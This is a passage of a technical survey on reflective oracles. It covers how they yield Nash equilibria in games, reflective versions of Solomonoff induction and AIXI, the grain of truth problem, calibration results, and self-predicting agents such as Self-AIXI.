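In general, a set of *n* queries with up to *B* calls per run gives a game with *n*(2*B* + 1) players. Each machine's output probability is a polynomial in the oracle's answer probabilities, and the copies provide as many independent answers as the polynomial requires. Ten queries with up to three calls per run would require 70 players.

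For such sets, correct answers exist because every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, so the proof does not need an infinite-dimensional theorem. Any method for finding Nash equilibria also finds the correct answers.

### How far players stop being special

Classical game theory starts with a list of the players. Fallenstein and colleagues object that players in the real world "are no more fundamentally special than rocks or clouds", and claim to provide a foundation for game theory that does not treat players as special.

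The one-query agent supports much of this claim. Its program has no list of players and treats everything outside itself the same way. Suppose we replace its opponent in Matching Pennies with a machine that tosses a biased coin and plays heads with probability 0.6. If the agent wants to match, *E* outputs 1 with probability 0.6, and the agent always plays heads. The same program plays an equilibrium strategy against another agent and exploits a biased coin, without having to work out which it is facing.

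Philosophers had already argued for this view of games. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Robert Stalnaker, who wrote in 1996 that the acts of other agents are "just facts about an uncertain world", like chance events and natural disasters. With a reflective oracle, agents can hold this view of one another and still all predict correctly.

Fallenstein claimed more cautiously in 2014 that a theory need not treat players as special, "at least not to the degree that classical game theory does". The equivalence with Nash equilibrium also requires every agent's counterfactual world program to contain the programs that the other agents really run. An agent with a false belief about its opponent still does what is best according to that belief, but the result need not be an equilibrium. Wyeth and colleagues relax this requirement by letting agents learn about one another over repeated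 play.

Knowing all of one another's code doesn't give agents enough information to coordinate. In the coordination game, the code is compatible with three outcomes, and the oracle determines which occurs. Two drivers who have never communicated can each be certain which side the other will choose, though nothing in their programs explains why. Wyeth and colleagues describe the oracle as selecting "a commonly-known fixed point" for the players' beliefs about one another. They also point out that classical theory doesn't explain well why players should learn to play one equilibrium rather than another.

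The oracle therefore doesn't solve the problem of choosing an equilibrium, which is much older than reflective oracles. Game theorists have tried to narrow down the set of Nash equilibria by adding further requirements, and some of these also apply here.

The *MIRIx Stanford report* adapts trembling-hand perfection, which requires a strategy to remain sensible if players sometimes make random mistakes. For oracles, this means adding a little noise to the answers and letting it shrink to zero. Suppose that two agents each get 1 if both take action 1, and nothing otherwise. Without noise, (0, 0) is an equilibrium, because neither agent can gain by changing alone. With any noise, each agent has some chance of taking action 1, so action 1 becomes strictly better for the other, and only (1, 1) remains. In the coordination game, however, all three equilibria remain.

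In *Cooperative Oracles*, Garrabrant (2017) proposed choosing among reflective oracles by how well the agents do. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no other available outcome makes someone better off without making anyone worse off. Requiring Pareto optimality would rule out (1/2, 1/2) in the coordination game but leave both (0, 0) and (1, 1).

The idea has more effect on agents that don't follow causal decision theory. Suppose two agents in the prisoner's dilemma each match the other's probability of cooperating. Any shared probability *c* is then consistent, and with the payoffs in the table each agent gets (1 + *c*)/3 on average. Garrabrant would choose the oracle with *c* = 1, so both cooperate. The idea doesn't change the result for the one-query agents, because mutual defection is their only consistent outcome.

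Ordinary Pareto optimality fails when applied to all machines at once, because every machine with a utility function has a counterpart with the opposite one, so any change that helps one machine hurts another. Garrabrant solves this by ignoring the interests of third parties that the players' programs never refer to. A later post, *Distributed Cooperation*, reports that there is a procedure for finding a Pareto-optimal equilibrium.

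All of this assumes that the agents consult the same oracle. Suppose agent 1 uses a reflective oracle in which the solution to the coordination game is (1, 1), and agent 2 uses one in which it is (0, 0). Agent 1 takes action 1, agent 2 takes action 0, and both get nothing. Each oracle is consistent for a world in which everyone uses it, but these agents use different ones. In Matching Pennies and the prisoner's dilemma, using separate oracles wouldn't change the outcome, because all reflective oracles agree about those games. Sharing an oracle matters when a game has more than one equilibrium and the oracle selects which one the agents play.

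Fallenstein and colleagues make it seem less arbitrary that agents share an oracle by treating the oracle as part of physics. They imagine agents in a simulated universe whose laws are defined in terms of the oracle. Every oracle device built in that universe gives access to the same oracle, much as every compass responds to the same magnetic field. This picture is coherent, but it relies on the laws of the agents' world to make them agree. The search by Leike and colleagues still requires agreement, because two versions that try candidates in different orders can converge to different oracles.

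The counterfactual world program is harder to defend. The only formal link between *W* and *W*\* is that they agree about the action the agent actually takes, which is too weak to guarantee a good decision. In the example with $20 and $15, suppose the agent has a faulty program that returns "$0" for action 0 and "$15" for action 1. *E* then outputs 1 with probability (0.75 − 0 + 1)/2 = 0.875, so the agent takes action 1 and receives $15. This matches the faulty program's output for action 1, so the program meets the condition. Its false prediction about action 0 is never tested, because the agent never takes that action.

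*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the general problem with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he can treat as a function that turns his inputs into rewards. Emmy has no such function because she is part of the world she is trying to improve. Fallenstein and colleagues use *W*\* to give an agent like Emmy such a function.

The suggestion to replace the robot's output signal is a partial answer, since it gives a definite way to build *W*\*. But someone has to identify the component that counts as the agent, which again gives one part of the world a special status. The method also assumes answers to disputed questions. For example, if the world contains an exact copy of the agent, replacing one output signal leaves the copy's action unchanged, so the agent still defects in a prisoner's dilemma against its own copy.

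The choice of counterfactual therefore affects which equilibrium the agents reach. The *MIRIx Stanford report* tried evaluating each action by what it indicates about the other players as well as what it causes, and concluded that mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma could then be an equilibrium. A commenter pointed out that the report's definition reduced to a much simpler condition. The respondent agreed that the definition was probably wrong and offered another, then decided that it seemed wrong too. Later work on self-predicting agents tries to do without a given counterfactual program.

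## Learning about a world that contains equally powerful reasoners

The agents in the previous section were given a world program and only had to choose an action. A learning agent has to work out from experience how its world behaves, including the other agents in it. The best-known idealised theory of such learning consists of Solomonoff induction, which predicts sequences, and AIXI, an agent that Marcus Hutter built on it. In their original form, neither can represent the hypothesis that the world contains a reasoner as powerful as itself.

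### Why the standard theory leaves out equals

Solomonoff induction, described in the first section, forecasts the next bit of a sequence by averaging the predictions of programs, with more prior weight for shorter ones. This average is called a mixture, and the programs are its hypotheses. After each bit, a hypothesis gains weight if it gave that bit a higher probability than the mixture did, and loses weight if it gave a lower one.

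Suppose there are only two hypotheses: "every bit is 1", with weight 1/4, and "every bit is a fair coin toss", with weight 3/4. Under the mixture, the probability that the first bit is 1 is 1/4 + 3/8 = 5/8. After ten 1s in a row, the weight of "every bit is 1" rises to about 0.997.

The mixture gives any run of 1s a probability of at least 1/4, because the hypothesis "every bit is 1" contributes that much by itself. In general, if a hypothesis ν has prior weight *w*, the mixture ξ satisfies ξ(*x*) ≥ *w* · ν(*x*) for every finite sequence *x*. This property, called dominance, is why the mixture learns. The probability of a run of 1s is the product of the mixture's forecasts for each successive 1. Since the product never falls below 1/4, at most 13 of those forecasts can be below 0.9.

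AIXI applies the same idea to choosing actions. In each round, the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. Its hypotheses are programs that produce observations and rewards in response to actions. It chooses the action with the highest expected total reward under the mixture. Later rewards count for less, which keeps the total finite.

In *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, Fallenstein and colleagues point out that forming the average requires a halting oracle, because some hypotheses never produce the next bit. As the first section explained, such a predictor can't be one of its own hypotheses. AIXI therefore can't accurately model a game against another AIXI, as MIRI's *New papers on reflective oracles and agents* mentions. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that AIXI isn't even limit computable, although a version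 that accepts slightly less than the best expected reward is.

An environment could exploit this gap by always outputting whichever bit the predictor considers less likely. The predictor would then never give the actual bit a probability above 1/2, however long it observed the sequence. Fallenstein and colleagues point out that one could do this to a real predictor.

### A predictor among its own hypotheses

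The reflective version replaces ordinary programs with oracle machines that read the bits so far and output the next one. If a machine might never stop, the completion fills in the missing part of its forecast. Any oracle machine can then estimate any hypothesis's forecast. We still have to show that some oracle machine can produce the mixture, which would make the mixture one of its own hypotheses.

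Fallenstein and colleagues do this with a method called rejection sampling:

1. Pick a machine at random, with probability equal to its prior weight.
2. Estimate the probability that the machine gives to the bits so far. Keep the machine with that probability, and otherwise return to step 1.
3. Use the machine to sample the next bit.

In the example with two hypotheses, after ten 1s the procedure keeps "every bit is 1" every time it picks that hypothesis, but keeps the fair coin only once in 1,024 picks on average. The machine that reaches step 3 is therefore "every bit is 1" with probability 0.997, which matches that hypothesis's updated weight.

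A comment on *single bit reflective oracles are enough* points out that this works only if a program can estimate the prior weights. Solomonoff induction usually gives a hypothesis a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, where *K* is the length in bits of its shortest description. A program can keep finding shorter descriptions but can't tell when it has found the shortest, so it can approximate the weight only from below. These weights also add up to less than 1.

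Leike and colleagues used the completion to handle such weights, and Wyeth and colleagues worked out the full construction. Let *h* be the sequence so far and *a* a possible next symbol. Let *S*(*x*) be the sum of *w*(ν) · ν(*x*) over all hypotheses ν. The natural forecast for *a* is *S*(*ha*)/*S*(*h*), but a program can approximate the numerator and denominator only from below. When its estimate of *S*(*h*) rises, its estimate of the forecast may fall, so the program never has a reliable lower bound to sample from.

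The solution is a machine *Q* that divides by a probability of its own instead. Let *Q̄* be the completed distribution of *Q*.

1. *Q* obtains its own text, as the recursion theorem allows.
2. *Q* uses the oracle to estimate *Q̄*(*h*), the probability that its completed forecasts gave to the sequence so far.
3. *Q* outputs *a* with probability *S*(*ha*)/*Q̄*(*h*). With any probability left over, it runs forever.

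The completion then distributes the leftover probability, which can only raise the forecasts. It follows that

*Q̄*(*ha*) = *Q̄*(*h*) · *Q̄*(*a* | *h*) ≥ *Q̄*(*h*) · *S*(*ha*)/*Q̄*(*h*) = *S*(*ha*) ≥ *w*(ν) · ν(*ha*).

*Q̄* therefore dominates every hypothesis. It is also one of the hypotheses, because it is the completion of an oracle machine. The definition isn't circular, because each forecast depends only on forecasts for shorter sequences, and *Q* queries the oracle about itself without running itself.

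The environment that outputs the less likely bit is now a hypothesis too. It queries the oracle on whether the predictor's forecast for a 1 is above 1/2 and outputs the opposite of the answer. Suppose this hypothesis has a weight of 0.2 and the others give a 1 an average probability of 0.7. The forecast is at least 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, whatever the environment does, so the oracle answers 1. The environment outputs 0, and its weight rises to 0.2/0.44, or about 0.45.

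If the others still average 0.7 for the next bit, they contribute only about 0.38 to the forecast. The contrarian environment now has enough weight to affect which side of 1/2 the forecast falls on. The only consistent solution is a forecast of exactly 1/2, with the environment outputting 1 with probability 0.26.

Fallenstein and colleagues state that the reflective predictor converges to perfect predictions in every environment that an oracle machine can produce, including this one. A prediction is perfect when it matches the true probability, and in this environment both settle at 1/2.

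Reflective AIXI extends this to actions. Its hypotheses are oracle machines that produce observations and rewards, and it can estimate the value of each action because rewards far in the future have little weight. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9 per round, all rewards after the first 100 rounds together contribute less than 0.003% of the maximum total.

Estimates can't show that two actions are exactly equal in value, so Leike and colleagues choose between actions with the one-query method from the previous section. They note that a deterministic optimal policy always exists, but that oracle machines typically can't carry it out. The one-query method gives a randomised policy that is an oracle machine, so other agents of the same kind can include it among their hypotheses. If the oracle is limit computable, the policy is too, whereas AIXI is not.

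### The grain of truth problem

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied games that the same players repeat forever. Each player starts with a prior over the others' strategies, updates it on what they do, and maximises expected reward. Kalai and Lehrer showed in 1993 that the players eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium if each prior gives positive probability to the strategies that the others actually use. They called this condition a grain of truth.

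The condition is hard to meet because the strategies players use depend on their priors. If an agent considers a long list of strategies that it and its opponent might use, the opponent's best strategy is usually not on the list, and adding it creates a new best strategy that isn't on the list either (Future of Humanity Institute, 2016). The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses of players whose priors cover that class.

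A prior can't give every possible strategy positive probability, because there are too many of them. Restricting the prior to the strategies of one known equilibrium works, but leaves the players nothing to learn.

Kalai and Lehrer's example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. For each round *t*, the strategy *g*ₜ cooperates until round *t* or until the opponent defects, and defects from then on. The class contains every *g*ₜ and the strategy that never defects first.

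Once either player has defected, every strategy in the class defects forever, so the best response is to do the same. Before that, the only decision is when to start defecting, so the best response is in the class whatever the prior. For example, with the payoffs from the previous section and a discount factor above 1/2, a player who is sure that its opponent will defect from round 10 does best to defect from round 9, which is *g*₉. Two players who each play a best response either cooperate forever or both defect from some round on.

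Leike and colleagues note that this class loses the property if it also includes Tit for Tat, which copies the opponent's previous action. After both players have defected, a player who suspects that the opponent uses Tit for Tat may do best to cooperate once to try to restore cooperation, but no strategy in the enlarged class does this.

### What the impossibility results rule out

John Nachbar proved that for games such as Matching Pennies, no class of strategies can meet all of the following conditions, as Wyeth and colleagues summarise them:

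- Each player learns to predict the other's actions.
- The class is closed under simple changes to strategies, such as swapping heads and tails.
- For every randomised strategy in the class, there is a deterministic one in the class that only ever takes actions to which the randomised one gives at least some fixed probability.
- Each player always has a nearly best response in the class.

Matching Pennies shows why these conflict. Suppose the first player, who wants to match, uses a nearly best response from the class. By the third condition, the class contains a deterministic strategy that resembles it. Swapping heads and tails in that deterministic strategy gives the opponent a strategy that never matches it. If the first player learned to predict this opponent, a nearly best response would match almost every time. But the first player's strategy gives the losing action at least the fixed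 probability in every round, so it can't be a nearly best response.

The class of oracle machines doesn't meet the third condition. Wyeth and colleagues describe a strategy that, in round *t*, queries the oracle about machine *t* on their list and takes the opposite action. If machine *t* is deterministic, the strategy is certain to differ from it in round *t*, so no deterministic machine can imitate the strategy in every round.

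Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved a different impossibility result. They add a small random number, drawn from a continuous range, to each player's payoffs. In Matching Pennies, a rational player randomises only if both actions have exactly the same expected payoff, and the added numbers make the probability of that zero. Players who don't randomise either fail to predict each other or fail to exploit what they can predict.

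Such payoffs don't arise in the reflective setting, because oracle machines have to produce the rewards and there are only countably many oracle machines. Wyeth and colleagues add that the completion influences the mixture enough to make two actions exactly equal in value, just as the forecast in the contrarian environment became exactly 1/2. The reflective result is consistent with Foster and Young's theorem because it covers different games and relies on an oracle that can produce exact ties.

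### The 2016 solution and its repair

Leike and colleagues solved the problem with a class of environments, in four steps:

1. Fix a reflective oracle, list all oracle machines, and complete each of them. The results are the possible environments.
2. Choose a prior that gives every environment a positive weight. The completed mixture is in the class and dominates it.
3. For any environment in the class, some oracle machine acts optimally. Since the mixture is in the class, this includes the agent that acts optimally under the mixture.
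4. Put several such agents into a computable game. For each agent, the game and the other agents together form one environment, which an oracle machine can simulate. That environment is in the class, so every agent's prior gives it positive probability.

The class contains every computable strategy and the best responses of agents that consider the whole class. Unlike the class in the prisoner's dilemma example, it doesn't depend on a particular game.

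Wyeth and colleagues, including two of the 2016 paper's three authors, say that paper "did not fully correctly formulate or prove" a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. Kalai and Lehrer's players know the game and hold separate beliefs about each opponent's strategy. The 2016 paper concentrated on unknown games, where agents need a different learning method, and never constructed the class of strategies that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem requires. It also claimed that all players must know that the others are Bayesian (that they maximise expected reward under an updated prior), which Wyeth and colleagues say the theorem doesn't require.

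The repair starts with a class of strategies, each an oracle machine that takes a player's history as input and outputs an action. Applying the construction of *Q* to these strategies gives a strategy ζ that belongs to the class and dominates every strategy in it. Each player uses ζ to predict each opponent's actions. The game and these predictions form an environment that an oracle machine can estimate, so the player's best response is also an oracle machine. Since ζ dominates that response, every player's beliefs contain a grain of truth about what the others do, and Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies.

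### Three results about equilibrium

How close agents come to equilibrium, and in what sense, depends on what they know at the start.

| Agents | What they know at the start | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | The game and one another's strategies | Play a subgame-perfect equilibrium from the first round |
| Bayesian | The game, but not one another's strategies | Eventually play much as in an approximate equilibrium |
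| Thompson sampling | Neither | Become ever more likely to use a nearly best response |

Informed agents don't need to learn. Each has a program that constructs the others' programs and computes a best response to them, and the recursion theorem again allows the programs to refer to one another. Leike and colleagues show that the resulting strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that they are optimal after every possible history, including those that never occur. This is stricter than a Nash equilibrium, which can depend on threats that a player would have no reason to carry out.

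Wyeth and colleagues use ζ to prove the result about Bayesian agents, which applies to infinitely repeated games in which the players see one another's actions. For every ε > 0, with probability 1, the players' behaviour eventually becomes and stays close to that of an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than ε by changing strategy. In Matching Pennies, if the players care little about future rounds, both end up choosing heads about half the time.

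This is surprising because nothing requires a Bayesian player to randomise. Wyeth and colleagues see no convincing reason for such a player to start with an equilibrium strategy. In rock, paper, scissors, a player whose opponent has usually chosen rock might choose paper. The players reach equilibrium only once they have learned to predict one another and no exploitable bias remains. The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium they reach, and the two players in the prisoner's dilemma example could end up in either lasting cooperation or lasting defection.

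### When a grain of truth is not enough

Agents that don't know the game may never come near an equilibrium, even though their priors contain a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues show this with two Bayesian agents playing Matching Pennies without knowing it. Agent 1, which wins when the pennies match, repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails. Agent 2 always plays heads. Agent 1 therefore gets an average reward of 2/3 and agent 2 gets 1/3.

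Agent 1 could win every round by always playing heads, and agent 2 could win every round by playing tails, tails, heads. But each has a dogmatic prior, which gives very high probability to worlds where any departure from its current policy leads to a reward of 0 forever. Departing can earn agent 2 at most 1 per round, so if it gives these worlds a combined probability above 2/3, its expected reward for departing is below the 1/3 it already gets. Likewise, agent 1 keeps its policy if it gives such worlds a combined probability above 1/3.

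Neither agent departs from its policy, so neither sees evidence against the possible worlds that deter it from doing so. Each agent's prior gives the real world positive probability, and each learns to predict the rewards for the actions it takes, but not what would happen if it acted differently. This problem doesn't arise in a known game, because the agents already know the payoff for every combination of actions.

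Thompson sampling, a method from the 1930s, solves the problem by making the agent explore. The agent picks one hypothesis at random according to their current weights, rather than averaging over all of them, and acts for a period as if it were true. It then updates the weights and picks again. Each period lasts until the remaining rounds carry only a fraction ε of the total weight of future rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99 and ε = 0.01, that is 459 rounds. Over time, ε shrinks towards zero, so the periods become longer.

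If the feared worlds have a combined weight of 0.9, an agent that uses Thompson sampling will pick some other world in about one period in ten. It may then depart from its usual policy, discover that its reward doesn't fall to 0 forever, and lower the weight of the worlds that predicted it would.

Leike and colleagues prove that when all agents use Thompson sampling over the reflective class, the probability that each agent's policy is within ε of a best response tends to 1. This holds in any computable game, even one that never repeats. The agents don't have to know at the start that other agents exist. If the oracle is limit computable, the agents' policies are too.

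Wyeth and colleagues require the prior's weights to add up to 1, because an agent can't pick a hypothesis at random otherwise. The usual weights of 2⁻ᴷ don't add up to 1. The oracle could complete each weight separately, but the total might still not be 1.

The guarantee is also limited because it compares the agent's policy only with the best one available from its current position. If a feared disaster is real, exploration may cause it, and an agent that can only get 0 from then on counts as acting optimally. The agents also don't learn what would happen after histories that never occur, so the equilibrium generally isn't subgame perfect. Leike and colleagues consider this unavoidable when agents don't know the game.

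All three results assume that the agents share one oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify for people. They speculate that it may suit groups that already cooperate to some extent, such as members of a common culture, or the parts of a single mind.

### Rules that cover only part of the data

A predictor that belongs to its own hypothesis class can also use that fact to learn about sequences that no hypothesis describes completely. Suppose that every even bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd bits follow no computable pattern. A good predictor should learn the rule for the even bits, although it can't learn the odd ones. The same problem arises when a program learns to label examples that an adversary chooses, because the labels may follow a simple rule even if the examples don't.

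Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane showed that ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail at this. They used the predictor's own forecasts to choose the odd bits so that, at infinitely many even positions, it assigns the correct bit a probability at least a fixed amount below 1. They also showed that a normalised version of the predictor, whose probabilities for the next bit add up to 1, learns every computable rule that exactly determines some of the bits.

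Kusum proves that the reflective predictor learns a broader class of rules. A rule specifies an interval, which can depend on the bits so far, for the probability that the next bit is 1. For the repetition rule, the interval at an even position contains only 1 if the previous bit was 1, and only 0 if it was 0. At odd positions, the interval runs from 0 to 1, which allows any probability.

The proof compares the predictor ξ with a corrected version, ν, which projects ξ's forecast onto the interval the rule requires. If the forecast is already in the interval, ν keeps it. Otherwise, ν uses the nearest end of the interval. For example, if the rule requires a probability between 0.6 and 0.8 and ξ forecasts 0.5, ν forecasts 0.6.

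An oracle machine can calculate ν from ξ's forecasts, so ν is in the class and ξ dominates ν, which limits how much ν can outperform ξ. If *K* is the length in bits of the shortest description of the rule, and *C* is a constant that doesn't depend on the rule, ν never gives a sequence more than 2ᴷ⁺ᶜ times the probability that ξ gives it. ν's total advantage in log probability is therefore at most (*K* + *C*) ln 2.

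But ν gains on average whenever ξ's forecast is outside the interval. If the forecast is a distance *d* outside it, the expected gain is at least 2*d*². The expected sum of all these gains can't exceed the limit, so for any ε > 0, the expected number of forecasts that miss the interval by more than ε is at most

(*K* + *C*) ln 2 / (2ε²).

With a total description length *K* + *C* of 100 bits and ε = 0.1, this is 100 × 0.693/0.02, or about 3,466 errors over an infinite sequence. With ε = 0.01, it is about 347,000. Kusum gives no value for *C*, so the formula shows how the number of errors depends on the rule's complexity but can't be used to predict that number for a particular rule.

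The same comparison gives a tighter limit for the repetition rule. Here ν always gives the correct even bit probability 1, so each time ξ gives it less than 0.9, ν gains more than ln(1/0.9), or about 0.105. With the same 100 bits, this can happen at most 657 times, whatever the odd bits are.

The argument doesn't work for ordinary Solomonoff induction, because ν depends on forecasts that the ordinary hypotheses can't compute. Lattimore and colleagues asked whether their normalised predictor also learns rules that give only probabilities, such as "every even bit is 1 with probability 0.7". Kusum proves that the reflective predictor learns such rules, but the question is still open for the normalised one.

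### Calibration

A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, among the bits to which it gives a 60% chance of being 1, about 60% should be 1. The statistician Philip Dawid showed that a Bayesian predictor's prior assigns probability 1 to the predictor being calibrated, but that prior could be wrong. Kusum proves that the reflective predictor is calibrated on every sequence, for any range of forecasts that it uses often enough. Forecasts near the ends of the range get less weight, because a machine can't determine exactly whether a forecast lies within the range.

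The proof again uses a corrected version of the predictor. Suppose ξ keeps forecasting 0.6, but 70% of those bits turn out to be 1. A hypothesis that replaces 0.6 with 0.7 and otherwise copies ξ would gain an average of about 0.0216 in natural-log likelihood per forecast. If this hypothesis takes 100 bits to describe, then after about 3,200 such forecasts its total gain would be more than dominance allows.

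This also covers an opponent that no oracle machine could implement, one that sees ξ's exact forecasts and always chooses the less likely bit. Every forecast above 0.55 is then followed by a 0, so ξ wouldn't be calibrated if it made infinitely many of them. The same applies to forecasts below 0.45. So after finitely many bits, all of ξ's forecasts must lie between 0.45 and 0.55, and the same argument works for any narrower range around 1/2.

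In all of these proofs, the comparison hypothesis is one that a machine can compute from the predictor's forecasts. Kusum also constructs a predictor for which every hypothesis in the class has this property. This predictor stores the hypotheses' forecasts in its own forecasts after the sequences 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on. For example, it stores a forecast of 0.6 as 1/3 + 0.6/3, or about 0.533. A machine can recover the original by multiplying by 3 and subtracting 1.

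No sequence begins with more than one of these strings, so the change affects at most one forecast along any sequence. It lowers a sequence's probability by at most a factor of 3, so the new predictor still dominates the class. It is an open question whether every hypothesis is also computable from the original predictor's forecasts.

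## Agents that predict their own actions

The learning agents in the previous section predicted what their environment would do after each possible action, but they planned their own later actions rather than predicting them. A self-predictive agent predicts the whole history, including its own future actions.

In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) illustrates why this matters with an example he credits to Samuel Alexander. A robot cleans up a nuclear disaster site where radiation in some rooms can flip bits in its hardware and make it misbehave. AIXI would keep returning to these rooms, each time planning to behave properly.

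Suppose a visit is worth 1 if the robot behaves properly and 0 if it misbehaves, and staying outside is worth 0.5. If the robot misbehaves on 70% of visits, entering is worth only 0.3 on average. AIXI values entering at 1, because its plan contains only proper behaviour. An agent that predicts its own actions can learn the 70% figure and stay outside.

A mixture that forecasts only observations and rewards needs a hypothesis class that contains the environment in order to learn reliably. If it also forecasts the agent's actions, the class has to contain the environment and the agent together. But the agent's actions depend on its forecasts, which depend on the class, so this requirement is another version of the grain of truth problem.

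Ordinary Solomonoff induction doesn't solve the problem of predicting one's own actions, because an agent that acts on the forecasts of a mixture of programs isn't one of the programs in that mixture. Wyeth reports that he and Hutter found action sequences for which even the forecasts of observations fail to converge, although nobody knows whether AIXI would take those actions. With a reflective oracle, the agent is itself an oracle machine, so a mixture of oracle machines can include it.

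### Replacing a plan with a forecast

Wyeth and colleagues use this fact to complete part of the theory of Self-AIXI, an agent that Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023. The question is whether an agent that is uncertain about its own strategy can hold consistent beliefs about that strategy and use them instead of planning.

Programs that learn from rewards often search through possible sequences of future actions, which takes a lot of computation. With two actions per step, there are 1,024 sequences of ten actions. Some systems narrow the search by training a model to imitate its results, and Self-AIXI drops the search entirely.

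The agent has a mixture ξ over environments and a mixture ζ over policies, which are rules for choosing actions from the history so far. At each step, it does the following:

1. For each available action, suppose that the agent takes it now.
2. Forecast the observations and rewards that follow with ξ, and the agent's own later actions with ζ.
3. Take the action with the highest expected total reward.

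The agent optimises only its current action. But it chose all its past actions using step 3, so ζ can learn to predict actions chosen this way. Once it does, its predictions of the agent's later actions account for the agent optimising those too.

Wyeth and colleagues use much the same argument as for reflective AIXI to prove that this policy belongs to the class ζ covers, so ζ learns to predict it. The strongest version of the result uses the same oracle for policies and environments. This is easier to justify than an oracle shared by separate agents, because the policy and environment models belong to one agent.

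However, correct self-prediction doesn't guarantee good decisions. Catt and colleagues' argument that Self-AIXI eventually acts as well as AIXI also requires, roughly, that the agent's predicted later behaviour not be much further from optimal after an unusual action than after its usual ones. Wyeth and colleagues note that nobody has shown that this condition holds for any combination of policies and environments. Wyeth thinks it essentially assumes the conclusion, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* reports that it fails for Solomonoff mixtures.

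The "sink or swim" example, which Wyeth credits to a researcher known as Diffractor, shows what can go wrong. An agent wants to reach another island and could easily swim there, but after jumping into the water it could also choose to sink. Staying is worth 0.5, arriving 1 and drowning 0. If the agent predicts that it would swim with probability *p*, it values jumping at *p*. With *p* = 0.4, it stays on the shore and never finds out that it would have swum.

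A planner would choose the whole sequence "jump, then swim", which is worth 1. The self-predictive agent could learn the same behaviour if waves sometimes washed it into the water. It would then choose to swim, *p* would rise above 0.5, and it would start to jump. So an agent that looks one step ahead can build up a plan, but only in situations that it actually reaches.

### Treating an action as evidence

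Wyeth replaces the two mixtures with a single reflective Solomonoff mixture ξ, whose hypotheses generate the agent's actions as well as its observations and rewards. After a history *h*, the agent takes an action *a* that maximises

E[total discounted reward | *h*, *a*],

where the expectation uses ξ. The agent evaluates each action by updating its beliefs as if it had just seen itself take it. This is action-evidential decision theory, which counts what an action indicates about the world as well as what it causes.

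There are two reasons for this rule. The first is that an action can carry information about the world, for example when another agent runs the same code. The second is that an agent that conditions only on its current action still predicts its later ones, so the robot can allow for the radiation. Wyeth and colleagues point out that a formula in the original Self-AIXI paper leaves out the update on the latest action. Taken literally, the formula would make the agent use a kind of causal decision theory.

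Using one mixture instead of two makes less difference than one might expect. An oracle machine can combine the action forecasts of one separate mixture with the environment forecasts of the other, so the combination is one of ξ's hypotheses. Conversely, ξ's action forecasts form a policy, and its forecasts of observations and rewards form an environment. If this policy and environment have prior weights of 0.01 and 0.02 in the separate mixtures, the two mixtures combined give every history at least 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 times the probability that ξ gives it. An agent with either kind of model can therefore learn whether its actions are linked to the rest of the world.

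Wyeth considers an agent whose hardware sometimes changes its actions. He argues that the agent's forecasts converge to the true values if every action always keeps some fixed chance of occurring. The agent then selects a nearly optimal action in the limit. He acknowledges that this assumption "smuggles in" exploration. The rule doesn't correct a fault that always swaps two actions, so the agent selects the action it wants and the other one happens.

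Wyeth also tried to prove that an agent's policy is nearly optimal if the agent is confident enough in the true hypothesis, in which it follows its own rule in the real environment. The condition was that ξ gives this hypothesis a weight of at least 1 − δ, for a small enough δ. Wyeth has since marked the theorem as broken, because the agent can underestimate the value of actions that it doesn't take.

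The swimmer example shows how this can happen. Let δ = 0.01, so that the agent is 99% sure of the true hypothesis about itself, and suppose the other 1% of the weight is on a hypothesis in which it jumps and drowns. If the agent's rule leads it to stay, the true hypothesis assigns probability 0 to jumping. Updating on a jump therefore eliminates the true hypothesis and leaves only the one in which the agent drowns. Jumping then looks worthless, so the agent stays, as the true hypothesis predicted, and gets only half of what it could have had.

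Wyeth doubts that the theorem is true as stated, but suggests that cooperative oracles might repair it. He also asks what would happen if the agent read its own source code and became almost certain of its future decisions. The reflective mixture never gives a finite history a probability of exactly 0, so a forecast always exists for every action. It is an open problem how good these forecasts are when learning drives an action's probability close to 0.

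### Agents inside the universe they predict

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* builds a theory of several such agents. Each hypothesis is a "universe", which generates both the agent's actions and its observations. The agent updates on its own actions, so its choices can change its beliefs about the other agents. In the main version, the agent uses the updated forecasts to plan all its future actions. In other versions, it plans only a fixed number of steps ahead and predicts its actions after that, as Self-AIXI does.

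The agent's beliefs about itself and its environment may be linked from the start. Suppose a policy has prior weight 0.1, an environment that contains a copy of it also has weight 0.1, and the pair has weight 0.05. If the beliefs were independent, the pair would have weight 0.01. The paper measures the link by the logarithm of the ratio of these two pair weights, here log 5. A Solomonoff prior favours such links because a description of a universe with two copies of an agent only needs to specify that agent once.

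Predicting their own actions can lead identical agents to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. In the paper's example, each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The agents play repeatedly but care only about the current round. Each gives prior weight α to the hypothesis that its opponent is an exact copy, and 1 − α to the hypothesis that its opponent's policy is drawn independently from the same distribution.

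Let *A* be the current weight of the copy hypothesis. Cooperating instead of defecting raises the payoff from 1 to 2 if the opponent is a copy, and lowers it by 1 if the opponent is independent. The expected gain from cooperating is therefore *A* − (1 − *A*), and the agent cooperates once *A* exceeds 1/2.

Suppose that α = 0.25, half of the policies in the prior defect in the first round, and a quarter defect in both of the first two. Both agents begin by defecting. An exact copy was certain to defect too, but an independent opponent had a 50% chance of doing so, so *A* rises to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.4. After a second round of mutual defection, *A* is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.75 × 0.25), or about 0.57. Both agents cooperate from the third round on.

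The result depends on the prior. If half the prior weight were on policies that defect forever whenever the opponent does, mutual defection could never raise *A* above 0.4, and the agents would never cooperate.

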